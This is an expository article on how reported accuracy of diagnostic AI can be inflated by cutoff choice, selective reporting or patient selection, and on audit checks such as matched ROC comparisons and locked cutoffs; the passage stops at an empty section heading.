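# Audit checks for cutoff exploitation in evaluations of diagnostic AI

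## Scores, cutoffs and how a headline figure can rise without a better test

A diagnostic AI system uses patient data, such as a chest X-ray, a tissue slide or blood results, to estimate whether the patient has a particular disease. The estimate is usually a score, either a probability between 0 and 1 or another number that rises as disease becomes more likely. Doctors must decide whether to act, so somebody sets a cutoff, and every patient whose score reaches it counts as positive. The accuracy figures that developers publish and hospitals compare depend on both the scores and the cutoff.

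A published figure can therefore improve even though the scores separate sick from healthy patients no better. Cutoff exploitation is an improvement of this kind that comes from the choice of cutoff, reported results or patients, or from shaping scores around the cutoff. To rule it out, an evaluator can compare systems across all cutoffs, find out when and on which data the developer set the cutoff, and check how the results change when the cutoff moves slightly. The evaluator can also look for scores clustered near the cutoff and recompute the figures for other groups of patients. Under three reporting guidelines for medical AI (TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI and CLAIM), authors should disclose some of the information these checks require.

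### From a score to four counts

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through the arithmetic for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The data cover 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At a cutoff of 10%, ADNEX classified 578 women as positive. Of these, 414 had a malignant tumour (true positives) and 164 a benign one (false positives). Among the 316 women below the cutoff, 296 had a benign tumour (true negatives) and 20 a malignant one (false negatives).

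The usual performance figures are all ratios of those four counts:

- Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases called positive: 414 of 434, or 95.4%.
- Specificity is the share of healthy cases called negative: 296 of 460, or 64.3%. The other 35.7% is the false-positive rate.
- Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of positive calls that are correct: 414 of 578, or 71.6%.
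- Accuracy is the share of all calls that are correct: 710 of 894, or 79.4%.
- Prevalence is the share of cases that have the disease: 434 of 894, or 48.5%. It describes the patients and has nothing to do with the model.

A cutoff's operating point is the sensitivity and specificity it produces. Inácio, Rodríguez-Álvarez and Gayoso-Diz (2020), in *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests*, count a score of c or more as positive, so sensitivity is the fraction of diseased patients who score at or above c, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of healthy patients who do. Lowering c can only raise both. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* gives the example of a cutoff on PSA density (a blood marker divided by prostate volume) that decides who gets a biopsy. Lowering it from 0.08 to 0.05 raised sensitivity from 98% to 99.6% and lowered specificity from 16% to 3%.

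Two graphs show a test's performance at every cutoff. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the cutoff varies. The area under it (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers call recall.

Accuracy needs more suspicion than the other ratios. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, writes it as a weighted average:

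accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

When a disease is rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on specificity. Metz gives the example of a physician who ignores all evidence and declares every patient healthy. If 5% of the patients have the disease, that physician is right 95% of the time.

### Three systems

In this example, one patient in ten has the disease. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, with a mean of 0 for healthy patients and 1.5 for diseased patients. Real scores may not follow this model. Metz concedes that nobody can prove it even for idealised experiments, though it has long worked well in experimental psychology. Under the model, a cutoff c gives a specificity of Φ(c) and a sensitivity of 1 − Φ(c − 1.5), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

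System A has a cutoff of 0.75, halfway between the two means. System B is the same model with the cutoff raised to 2.0, so every patient keeps the same score. System C is a better test because diseased patients score 2.0 on average, while healthy patients score as before. The table shows C at both cutoffs.

| System | Cutoff | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
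| A | 0.75 | 77.3% | 22.7% | 77.3% | 27.5% |
| B | 2.0 | 30.9% | 2.3% | 91.0% | 60.1% |
| C, at A's cutoff | 0.75 | 89.4% | 22.7% | 78.5% | 30.5% |
| C, at B's cutoff | 2.0 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 93.0% | 70.9% |
| Everyone called healthy | none | 0% | 0% | 90.0% | undefined |

System B's developer could truthfully announce in a press release that accuracy had risen from 77% to 91%, that false positives had fallen by nine tenths and that precision had more than doubled. Among 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 are ill, the change cuts false positives from 2,040 to 205 but raises the number of ill patients missed from 227 to 691.

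System B's 91% accuracy is only one percentage point higher than that of calling everyone healthy, shown in the last row of the table. No cutoff on these scores would do much better, since the highest accuracy available is about 91.2%, at a cutoff near 2.2. Judged by accuracy, System A is worse than no test at all, which is absurd given that it finds three quarters of the sick. The Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and so ignores prevalence, is higher for A (0.55) than for B (0.29).

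### Splitting a gain in two

Suppose the developer replaces A with C and raises the cutoff to 2.0 in the same release. Accuracy goes from 77.3% to 93.0%, a gain of 15.6 points before rounding. How much of it did the better scores earn? One way to answer is to put an intermediate step between the old system and the new one, namely the old scores at the new cutoff, which is System B:

gain = [accuracy of B − accuracy of A] + [accuracy of C at B's cutoff − accuracy of B]

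The first bracket is the movement along the old ROC curve, which is 13.7 points here. The second is the movement of the curve itself, which is 1.9 points. The split depends on the order of the steps. Applying the new scores first and then the new cutoff attributes 1.2 points to the scores and 14.4 to the cutoff, but the cutoff accounts for most of the rise in either order.

Only the small part of the gain supports a claim of a better test, and accuracy understates it. At a false-positive rate of 2.3%, C finds 50.0% of the diseased patients, while the old scores found 30.9%. That is 191 more people out of every 1,000 who are ill, but it adds only 1.9 points to accuracy because only a tenth of the patients are ill. Ranking by accuracy can even put the better test below the worse one. At A's cutoff, C's accuracy is 78.5%, twelve points below B's.

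Holding the cutoff fixed works in this example because the healthy scores have the same distribution in all three systems. Real systems seldom share a scale, so an evaluator would instead match their false-positive rates and compare sensitivities, or match sensitivities and compare false-positive rates.

One operating point per system is not enough to distinguish a better test from a different cutoff. Metz describes two tests on the same 1,200 cases, 200 of them diseased. One test finds 140 of the diseased cases and raises 100 false alarms; the other finds 80 and raises 40. Each is right in 1,040 cases, or 87%. Metz shows that the two operating points fit either a single shared ROC curve or two separate curves. If the tests share a curve, they are equally good and either could match the other's results with a different cutoff, but if the curves are separate, one test is better.

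Changing the cutoff can greatly change a model's sensitivity and specificity. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) reports on language models that classify medical images by the probability they give to an answer. In one task, the default cutoff of 0.5 gave a sensitivity of 0.994 and a specificity of 0.108, so the model called almost every imaging study abnormal. A cutoff of 0.899 on the same scores gave a sensitivity of 0.740 and a specificity of 0.819. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 0.55 to 0.78 with no change to the model.

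Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, compared the effect of changing the cutoff with the effect of changing the model. They trained eight standard image classifiers to find pneumonia in children's chest X-rays, and the eight differed by only 0.026 in AUC. Replacing the default cutoff with one chosen on separate validation images changed balanced accuracy by 0.090 on average. Because these are different metrics, comparing them slightly exaggerates how much more the cutoff mattered. The models' balanced accuracy ranged from 0.768 to 0.828, a difference of 0.060, so the cutoff still mattered more than the model. These results come from one dataset with 618 test images.

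Choosing a cutoff is legitimate. When the scores of sick and healthy patients overlap, no cutoff separates them cleanly, so somebody has to pick a compromise. The clinicians whom Van Calster and colleagues cite would accept any cutoff from 5% to 40% for ADNEX, depending on how they weigh a missed cancer against needless surgery. System B could be the right choice for a clinic where a positive result leads straight to a dangerous operation. The problem is presenting its 91% as evidence that the test has improved.

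### Four forms of cutoff exploitation

In the simplest form of cutoff exploitation, a developer moves the cutoff along an unchanged ROC curve, reports whichever figure rose, and presents the result as System B, an advance on System A. Anyone who has the scores can detect this.

A developer can also choose the cutoff, or which cutoffs to report, after seeing the test results. A developer who tries fifty cutoffs on the test cases and publishes the best one has fitted the cutoff to chance features of that sample, which new patients will not share. Arredondo Montero (2025), in *A tailored fit that doesn't fit all*, reviewed the methodological literature and concluded that diagnostic studies often inflate sensitivity and specificity by deriving and testing a cutoff on the same data, and seldom acknowledge it.

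How much this inflates the figures varies a good deal. *CARE-X* (2026), which presents a radiology model, discloses that its developers picked cutoffs on the same 1,047 radiographs they used for evaluation. When they instead chose each cutoff on two thirds of the images and applied it to the remaining third, no sensitivity or specificity changed by more than 0.038. Vangala and colleagues found a larger gap. Cutoffs picked on their test images gave a balanced accuracy 0.083 higher, on average, than cutoffs picked on validation images. Their test images also differ measurably from their training images, so part of that gap probably reflects the change of data rather than the use of test images to pick cutoffs.

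Shaping the scores around a known cutoff is harder to spot than moving the cutoff, because a log of the cutoff's history would show no change. For example, subtracting 1.25 from all of System A's scores and leaving the cutoff at 0.75 gives exactly the same results as System B. This uniform shift doesn't change the ROC curve, which Inácio and colleagues point out depends only on the order of the scores. A developer could also slightly shift only the scores near the cutoff, which would leave most of the distribution looking normal.

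Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, which tests activation steering, a technique that adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations without retraining it. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, on 624 chest X-rays. At a fixed cutoff of 0.5, steering Google's MedGemma with a vector built from statements about pneumonia raised F1 from 0.576 to 0.868. A control vector built from yes-style and no-style prompts, with no disease content, raised it to 0.873. They then gave each version its own cutoff, chosen on 100 other images. With these cutoffs, F1 was 0.891 for unsteered MedGemma and 0.885 for the pneumonia-steered version. Steering had moved scores across the 0.5 cutoff without making the model better at finding pneumonia.

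One of the three models tested, NV-Reason, did keep its gain under separate cutoffs, with F1 rising from 0.769 to 0.862 with the pneumonia vector. However, 390 of the 624 images were pneumonia cases, so labelling every image positive would also give an F1 of 0.769, the same as the unsteered baseline. At its cutoff, the baseline may well have been labelling nearly every image as pneumonia. If so, the F1 gain alone does not show how much the scores themselves improved.

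The remaining form changes the patients and leaves the scores and cutoff alone. Part of the effect is arithmetic. If System B is moved from a population where 10% are ill to one where 5% are, its accuracy rises from 91.0% to 94.4% with sensitivity and specificity fixed. Precision also depends on prevalence, through Bayes' formula, and would fall.

Sensitivity and specificity can also shift, because "diseased" covers both early and advanced illness. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, describe how a test's performance varies between patient groups. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when studies recruit patients and controls separately, the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls unusually healthy, so both figures come out too high. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis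 Screening and Detection* raises the same concern about vendor-assembled datasets, which may contain more obvious disease than a screening clinic would see.

Comparing ROC curves can fail to reveal this form. Suppose a developer drops the mild cases from System A's test set, and the remaining diseased patients have a mean score of 2.0 with the same spread. System A's curve is then identical to System C's. Metz warned in a footnote that although the curve does not depend on how common the disease is, it may depend on the mixture of early and advanced cases. Distinguishing an easier test set from a better system requires testing both systems on the same patients, or on patients with a comparable range of illness.

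None of these forms of exploitation requires intent. Farina and colleagues were testing whether steering worked, and they published the control that removed most of the apparent gain. *Digital Pathology with AI for Cervical Biopsies* describes a dataset that its developers deliberately filled with high-grade lesions, and warns that its predictive values would be lower at ordinary prevalence. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target, doesn't require intent either. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026), citing Manheim and Garrabrant, notes that the effect can arise through selection alone as well as through adversarial behaviour. A team that trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the best accuracy at 0.5 has selected for scores that happen to separate cases well at 0.5, even if nobody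 on the team has thought about the cutoff.

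## Comparing whole ROC curves instead of single points

An evaluator who has an old and a new system's scores for the same patients can draw both ROC curves. If only the cutoff has moved, the two curves will be identical.

### Building a curve from sorted scores

With four diseased and five healthy patients, the ROC curve starts at a cutoff above every score, where nobody tests positive and the true and false positive rates are both zero. As the cutoff drops past one patient at a time, each diseased patient moves the curve up by a quarter, and each healthy patient moves it right by a fifth.

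| Cutoff | Patient with that score | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | diseased | 25% | 0% |
| 0.85 | diseased | 50% | 0% |
| 0.71 | healthy | 50% | 20% |
| 0.64 | diseased | 75% | 20% |
| 0.50 | healthy | 75% | 40% |
| 0.43 | healthy | 75% | 60% |
| 0.38 | diseased | 100% | 60% |
| 0.22 | healthy | 100% | 80% |
| 0.10 | healthy | 100% | 100% |

Each step to the right adds a strip 0.2 wide and as tall as the sensitivity at that point. The AUC is therefore 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 1 + 1) = 0.80. Counting pairs gives the same answer. Four diseased and five healthy patients make 20 pairs, and the diseased patient has the higher score in 16 of them. The two methods agree because the height of each strip is the share of diseased patients who score higher than that healthy patient. A tied pair counts as half.

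For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, 434 malignant and 460 benign tumours make 199,640 pairs. Van Calster and colleagues report an AUC of 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.93), so the malignant tumour had the higher score in about nine pairs out of ten.

### Matching the three systems

In the running example, the difference between a random diseased score and a random healthy one is normally distributed with a standard deviation of √2. If the group means are d apart, the AUC is Φ(d/√2), which is 0.856 for System A and 0.921 for System C. System B has the same scores as A, so its AUC is also 0.856 and doesn't show the improvement reported in its press release.

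It is hard to tell what a rise of 0.065 in AUC means for patients. Matching the systems on one error rate and comparing them on the other gives a result that is easier to interpret.

| Held equal | Compared | A and B (shared curve) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate 2.3% | Sensitivity | 30.9% | 50.0% |
| False-positive rate 22.7% | Sensitivity | 77.3% | 89.4% |
| Sensitivity 30.9% | False-positive rate | 2.3% | 0.6% |
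| Sensitivity 77.3% | False-positive rate | 22.7% | 10.6% |

C wins every row. At A's sensitivity, it would raise about 950 false alarms among 9,000 healthy patients, where A raises 2,040.

With real systems, the procedure is:

1. Score the same patients with both systems.
2. Choose the specificity that the clinic needs before looking at either curve. If nobody has stated one, use the old system's published specificity.
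3. Find the cutoff that gives this specificity on each system's own scale, and compare the sensitivities.
4. Do the reverse, fixing sensitivity and comparing specificities.
5. Put a paired confidence interval around each difference.

The cutoffs in steps 3 and 4 come from the test data, so the resulting figures are good for comparing the systems but predict performance on new patients poorly.

Pairing matters because the same difficult patients tend to lower both systems' AUCs. Suppose two AUCs differ by 0.04, each has a standard error of 0.02, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The paired 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.005 to 0.075. An evaluator who ignored the pairing would get an interval from about −0.015 to 0.095 and conclude that the systems might be equal.

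The bootstrap produces such an interval by resampling patients. In each round, the evaluator draws patients at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, keeping each patient's two scores together, then finds the matched cutoffs again and records the difference in sensitivity. After, say, 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. DeLong's method, from 1988, uses a formula to calculate an interval for a difference in AUC, based on how each patient's score ranks against the scores of patients with the opposite disease status. It doesn't cover sensitivity at a fixed specificity, so that comparison needs the bootstrap or a similar method.

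Finding the cutoffs again in every round is worthwhile because they can depend on only a few patients. With 100 healthy patients, the cutoff for a 2.3% false-positive rate depends on the two or three highest scores among them, and those scores could easily differ in another sample.

An evaluator can sometimes rule out a moved cutoff without drawing a curve. Sensitivity and specificity never rise together along a single curve, so if both rise on the same patients, the scores must have changed. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of this kind for Celsus, a commercial breast cancer detector tested in Moscow. As its developer updated it, sensitivity rose from 0.62 to 0.85, specificity from 0.84 to 0.93 and AUC from 0.73 to 0.91.

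It is less clear whether both versions were tested on the same patients. The protocol measured these figures on 100 mammography studies, half of them with pathology. On an evenly split set, accuracy must equal the average of sensitivity and specificity. For the later version of Celsus, both are 0.89. For the earlier version, the average is 0.73 but the reported accuracy is 0.77, which would fit a set in which about a third of the studies showed pathology. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, but an evaluator should ask for it before crediting the whole gain to the system.

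### When the curves cross

System C's curve lies above System A's everywhere, so C is easy to rank above A. A hypothetical rival to A has the same score distribution for healthy patients, but its scores for diseased patients have a mean of 2.37 and a standard deviation of 2. It scores some diseased patients far above the healthy ones and others no higher than healthy patients. Its AUC is 0.856, the same as A's.

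At a false-positive rate of 2.3%, the rival finds 57.4% of diseased patients and A finds 30.9%. But at a sensitivity of 95%, which a clinic might require to rule disease out, A raises false alarms in 56% of healthy patients and the rival in 82%. The curves cross at a false-positive rate of about 26%, with the rival better below that rate and A better above it. *Diabetic Foot Ulcer Classification Models Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Techniques*, a systematic review, makes the same point about equal AUCs.

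Neither the AUC nor one matched point is enough to rank these two systems. The evaluator has to know where on the curve the clinic will operate and report both systems' performance there. Empirical curves from small samples can also cross by chance, so it's worth checking that the paired confidence interval for the difference excludes zero on each side of the crossing.

Plotting ROC curves is more useful for detecting cutoff exploitation than for judging one model, because the plot shows whether an old and a new operating point lie on the same curve, and where a new curve diverges from an old one. Van Calster and colleagues think the plot adds little beyond the AUC and a good measure of clinical utility, which may be right when judging one model.

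Partial AUC is meant to summarize only the relevant part of the curve in a single number. It measures the area where the false-positive rate is below a chosen maximum, or where the sensitivity is above a chosen minimum. For ADNEX, the partial area above a sensitivity of 80% is 0.14 out of a possible 0.20, which corresponds to an average specificity of about 70% over that range.

Van Calster and colleagues calculate partial AUC but reject the reasoning behind it. A requirement such as "at least 90% sensitivity" doesn't account for how many false alarms come with that sensitivity or how common the disease is, and how much sensitivity is worth having depends on both. Unlike full AUC, partial AUC also can't be interpreted simply as the share of correctly ordered pairs.

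A developer can also choose a partial AUC range that favors its own model. In the crossing example, both developers can correctly report a win, the rival's by using the partial area below a false-positive rate of 20% and A's by using the partial area above a sensitivity of 80%. If the curves don't cross, the choice of range can't reverse the ranking, but it can make a small advantage look large. A partial AUC deserves weight when the developer fixed the range before seeing the curves and reports the full AUC next to it.

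### Systems that answer only yes or no

Some products return a positive or negative call and no score. They have one operating point, so there is no curve to draw. Statistical software will nonetheless report an "AUC" by joining the point with straight lines to the bottom-left and top-right corners. With sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, the area under those two lines is

½ f s + ½ (1 − f)(s + 1) = ½ (1 + s − f),

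which is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

An "AUC" computed from yes/no calls depends on the cutoff, so it lacks the protection a full AUC gives against cutoff exploitation. If System A's developer released only the calls, A's "AUC" would be 0.773. System B, which has the same scores but a different cutoff, would get 0.643. System C at B's cutoff would get 0.739 and rank below A, although C is the better test. Comparing a yes/no "AUC" for one system with a full AUC for another is even worse, because part of the difference comes from the method of calculation.

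An evaluator who sees an AUC exactly equal to the average of sensitivity and specificity should ask how the developer calculated it. The early Celsus figures fit this pattern, since 0.62 and 0.84 average to the AUC of 0.73. This may be a coincidence, because Celsus produces scores between 0 and 1.

The best remedy is to ask the developer for the score behind each yes/no call, which most systems compute internally. If the scores aren't available, the developer might supply graded answers (say, five levels of suspicion) or run the product at several sensitivity settings, and each grade or setting gives another point. If the developer will release nothing more, the evaluator can still compare the single point with the full curve of a system that does have scores. A yes/no product with a sensitivity of 50% at a false-positive rate of 2.3% beats System A, because no cutoff on A's scores reaches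 that point. When both products give only yes/no answers, the evaluator can conclude that one is better only if it has both a higher sensitivity and a lower false-positive rate.

### AUC as a target

Moving the cutoff cannot raise an AUC, but developers can still try to get a good AUC in other ways, and there is evidence that medical researchers do.

Many papers label ranges of AUC, but their labels disagree. *MRI radiomics prediction modelling for pathological complete response to neoadjuvant chemoradiotherapy* calls 0.7 to 0.8 "fair" and 0.8 to 0.9 "good", while *Risk prediction models for dysphagia after radiotherapy* calls everything above 0.7 and up to 0.9 "excellent". Van Calster and colleagues hold that no AUC value makes a model useful. The review *Machine learning for violence prediction* (2025) declined to use the labels, arguing that researchers choose them after the fact and that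 the labels can inflate findings.

White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, tested whether the labels affect what researchers publish. They downloaded the PubMed database of medical abstracts in July 2022 and wrote a program to extract AUC values. Of more than 19 million abstracts, 96,986 contained at least one value, and together they contained 306,888. About 30% were confidence limits, which the team analysed separately. They sorted the rest into bins 0.01 wide and compared the counts with a smooth curve fitted to them.

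White and colleagues found too many AUC values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and too few just below, with discrepancies in the thousands. The counts should change smoothly around those numbers if nobody were aiming at them. The pattern remained when the researchers kept only the highest AUC from each abstract.

The program's mistakes probably did not create the pattern. In a check against 300 abstracts read by hand, the program correctly handled 98% of those with an AUC and 93% of those without. It made more mistakes at exactly 0.7 and 0.8, because it sometimes picked up a sentence about the labels instead of a result. Removing those mistakes would lower the counts at these two values and make the jump above them steeper.

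Publication bias is a more serious alternative explanation. Researchers may report honestly while journals reject papers with AUCs just below 0.8. White and colleagues therefore looked separately at *PLOS ONE*, which does not select papers for novelty or impact, and found a similar excess of values just above 0.8. This suggests that the excess comes from authors rather than editors. The comparison can't distinguish authors who re-analysed their data until the AUC passed 0.8 from authors who never submitted their weaker models, but both practices inflate published AUCs.

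The podcast Skeptics Guide to Emergency Medicine (2025) objected that abstracts highlight the best results and that the study team had not fully explored publication bias, but still concluded that AUC-hacking is probably happening. White and colleagues had anticipated the first objection, arguing that the best AUC in the abstract is probably also the best in the full paper, and is the one most worth hacking. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication.

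*Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (Ghimire, Chari and colleagues, 2026), a later review, offers weaker evidence. Of the 451 studies it found that reported an AUC, only 35 (7.8%) had one below 0.70. This could reflect selective reporting, but it could also mean that many outcomes in the field are fairly easy to predict. The average AUC was 0.86 whether or not the reviewers restricted it to models tested on separate data, which would be surprising if over-fitting explained most of the high values. The review's AUC bands are also too wide to show whether values cluster just above 0.8.

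White and colleagues' result concerns clinical prediction in general, and an AUC of 0.81 in a single paper is suspicious only if something else about the study is too. They list ways to inflate an AUC that an evaluator can look for: choosing the most flattering dataset, dropping patients who are difficult to fit, trying many models or random seeds and reporting the best, or rounding 0.79 up to 0.8. A pass mark creates the same temptation. Under the Moscow protocol, models needed an AUC of at least 0.81, a figure based on radiologists' own performance, and developers who missed it were told to update the model and repeat the test. Repeating a test on the same 100 studies makes a pass by chance more likely.

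Predictors recorded too late, such as a blood test taken after the diagnosis, can also lift the whole curve. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026) grouped fertility models by the treatment stage at which they were meant to be used. Models with a stated stage had average AUCs between 0.715 and 0.790. The nine models with no stated stage averaged 0.910, with a wide interval of 0.764 to 0.970. Most likely, some of the nine used information that doctors would not yet have had. Such a model would look better than one without late predictors at almost every matched specificity, so an evaluator needs to know when each input becomes available before trusting the curve.

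### What stays off the curve

An ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration, such as whether 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the disease. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, even though no woman would then reach the 10% cutoff for advanced surgery. The actual ADNEX probabilities were also too low on average, though by far less, as the data contained 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted.

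An ROC curve does not reflect how common a disease is, which is why some researchers prefer precision-recall curves for rare diseases. A curve pooled across all patients can also hide the fact that the system separates sick from healthy patients much less well in one subgroup.

A high AUC also doesn't mean that the chosen cutoff suits its use. The 10% cutoff for ADNEX implies that doctors would accept up to nine needless advanced operations to treat one cancer properly. Compared with giving all 894 women the advanced operation, ADNEX would spare 296 women with benign tumours and miss 20 cancers. At nine to one, those 20 cancers cancel out 180 of the spared operations, leaving a net benefit equal to 116 avoided operations, or about 13 per 100 women. At a different ratio, the same curve, with the same AUC of 0.91, could have a much larger net benefit or none. *Evaluation of performance measures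 in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the journal version of Van Calster and colleagues' paper, therefore recommends reporting AUC together with a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility and a plot of the scores in each patient group.

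## Whether the cutoff was fixed before the test data were seen

Comparing two ROC curves shows whether a new system's scores are better than the old one's. A hospital that buys the system also needs to know what sensitivity and specificity to expect at the developer's cutoff. The curves don't show whether those two figures are reliable, and they are reliable only if the developer set the cutoff before seeing how it performed on the test patients. A locked cutoff, which the developer fixes before scoring the test data and then applies unchanged, meets this condition.

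### Why the best cutoff in a sample looks too good

Suppose System A's developer calculates the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) at every cutoff on the test data and publishes the highest value. System A's best cutoff is in fact 0.75, where the true index is 0.55. Across samples, the index measured at 0.75 averages 0.55. The highest index in a sample is never lower than the index at 0.75, and it is higher whenever another cutoff scores better by chance. The published figure therefore averages more than 0.55, which is the most any cutoff can average on new patients.

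The size of the inflation depends on how noisy the estimates are. Suppose two cutoffs each have a true index of 0.55, estimated with a standard error of 0.10. If the errors were independent, the higher estimate would average about 0.61. Neighbouring cutoffs classify most patients identically, so their errors tend to be correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the average would be about 0.575. The inflation increases with the number of candidate cutoffs and decreases with sample size.

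Choosing the cutoff after seeing the test data usually inflates sensitivity more than specificity. In a sample of 100 patients with ten ill, each ill patient accounts for ten points of sensitivity, while each healthy patient accounts for about one point of specificity. If an ill patient scores 0.70, lowering the cutoff from 0.75 to 0.70 raises sensitivity by ten points and lowers specificity by one or two. Raising the cutoff past healthy patients' scores increases specificity without reducing sensitivity until the cutoff passes an ill patient's score. The cutoff with the highest Youden index in a sample therefore always coincides with an ill patient's score, and an evaluator who holds the data can check whether the reported cutoff does too.

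### Measuring the inflation on real patients

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured the effect with the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. They pooled 100 earlier studies with 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 had major depression, and treated the pool as the entire population, so they knew the true optimal cutoff and its accuracy. The Youden index peaked at a cutoff of 8, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%.

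The team then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes, treating each sample as a separate study. In each one, they picked the cutoff with the highest Youden index and recorded its sensitivity and specificity. With 100 participants per sample, the chosen cutoffs ranged from 2 to 21, and the cutoff was 8 in only 17% of samples. With 1,000 participants, the range narrowed to 5 to 11, but the cutoff was still 8 in only 33% of samples.

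An earlier study with the same design, *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates of depression screening tools* (2021), used data from 13,255 people who had completed the EPDS, a questionnaire for postnatal depression. The best cutoff in that population was 11. The cutoffs chosen in samples of 100 ranged from 5 to 17, and 30% of the samples gave the right one. In samples of 1,000, the range was 8 to 13, and 71% gave the right one. The table gives each study's average error, in percentage points, compared with the population's best cutoff.

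| Participants per sample | PHQ-9 sensitivity | PHQ-9 specificity | EPDS sensitivity | EPDS specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 | +0.6 | +6.5 | −1.3 |
| 200 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +4.2 | −1.1 |
| 500 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| 1,000 | +1.8 | −0.6 | +1.4 | −1.0 |

The 100 original PHQ-9 studies had a median of 194 participants, so the second row is probably closest to what readers of that literature have seen.

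These averages hide larger errors in individual samples. Specificity was 16 to 17 points below the population value where the chosen cutoff was 5 or lower, and 9 to 11 points above it where the cutoff was 11 or higher. Sensitivity was too high on average even in samples where the chosen cutoff was 8, the correct one, because 8 tends to be chosen in samples where it happens to perform well.

As a control, Levis and colleagues also applied a cutoff of 8 to every sample without any selection. The bias disappeared, with average errors no larger than 0.8 points at any sample size, so the selection of the cutoff was responsible, not small sample size alone. Small studies are still imprecise when the cutoff is locked. With ten cases, a sensitivity of 80% has a standard error of about 13 points.

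The mechanism behind these errors isn't specific to questionnaires, so it should also apply to AI, but the size of the error will vary with the number of cases, how far the scores overlap and the rule for choosing the cutoff. Although a questionnaire has only 28 possible scores and an AI system may give thousands, most of the extra cutoffs would classify nearly all patients the same way, so the scope for picking one that does well by chance grows more slowly than the number of cutoffs. In earlier simulations with hypothetical score distributions, including one by Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), choosing the cutoff from the data also exaggerated accuracy in small samples.

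The resampling also casts doubt on a common reason for changing a cutoff: that local patients are different. Across the 100 original PHQ-9 studies, the best cutoff ranged from 3 to 18. In a review of 172 depression screening studies that Levis and colleagues cite, 76% found a best cutoff that differed from the standard one, and 40% of those studies recommended their own cutoff for their population. Yet random samples of 100 from a single population produced an even wider range. A hospital that finds a new best cutoff in a small local sample may therefore be seeing only random variation.

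### Cutoffs that go unreported

Authors can also bias the literature by reporting only the cutoffs that did well. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues checked for this and reported their work in a conference abstract, published in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (2017). They obtained the original data for 13 of the 16 studies in a published meta-analysis of the PHQ-9, which let them calculate results at every cutoff, including those the authors had left out.

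Eleven of the 13 studies had published results at the standard cutoff of 10, but only three to six had published results at each of the other cutoffs. When the team compared the published results with the complete data, specificity agreed within 2% at every cutoff. Sensitivity agreed at a cutoff of 10 but differed by 5 to 15% at all the others.

The gap arose because authors reported results for cutoffs around the one that performed best in their own study. That cutoff was low where the questionnaire detected depression poorly and high where it detected depression well, so results for low cutoffs came from studies with poor sensitivity and results for high cutoffs from studies with good sensitivity. In the pooled published results, sensitivity even rose over part of the range as the cutoff went up.

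With complete data, sensitivity can't rise with the cutoff, since raising a cutoff can only lose true positives. The protocol for a later analysis, *The diagnostic accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-2 (PHQ-2), Patient Health Questionnaire-8 (PHQ-8), and Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) for detecting major depression*, calls such a result mathematically impossible in a single complete dataset. Readers can check for it in any vendor's brochure or review that lists sensitivity by cutoff. If sensitivity ever rises with the cutoff, the rows must be based on different sets of patients.

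Selective reporting also makes a test look more dependable than it is, because sensitivity appears to vary less between studies when each study's result comes from its best cutoff. The 2017 abstract reports a between-study variance in sensitivity of 1.95 at the standard cutoff and 0.68 at each study's best cutoff, both on the scale of its statistical model.

A well-known standard cutoff offers some protection against selective reporting, because readers notice when it is missing. In *Selective Cutoff Reporting in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies of the PHQ-9 and EPDS*, Neupane, Levis and colleagues suggest that the bias may depend on whether a test has such a cutoff. They compared these two questionnaires because the PHQ-9 has one, while the EPDS has only a range of common cutoffs, from 10 to 13. Most AI scores have less protection than either, because there is usually no cutoff that readers would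 expect to see except the software default of 0.5.

### When imaging studies chose their cutoffs

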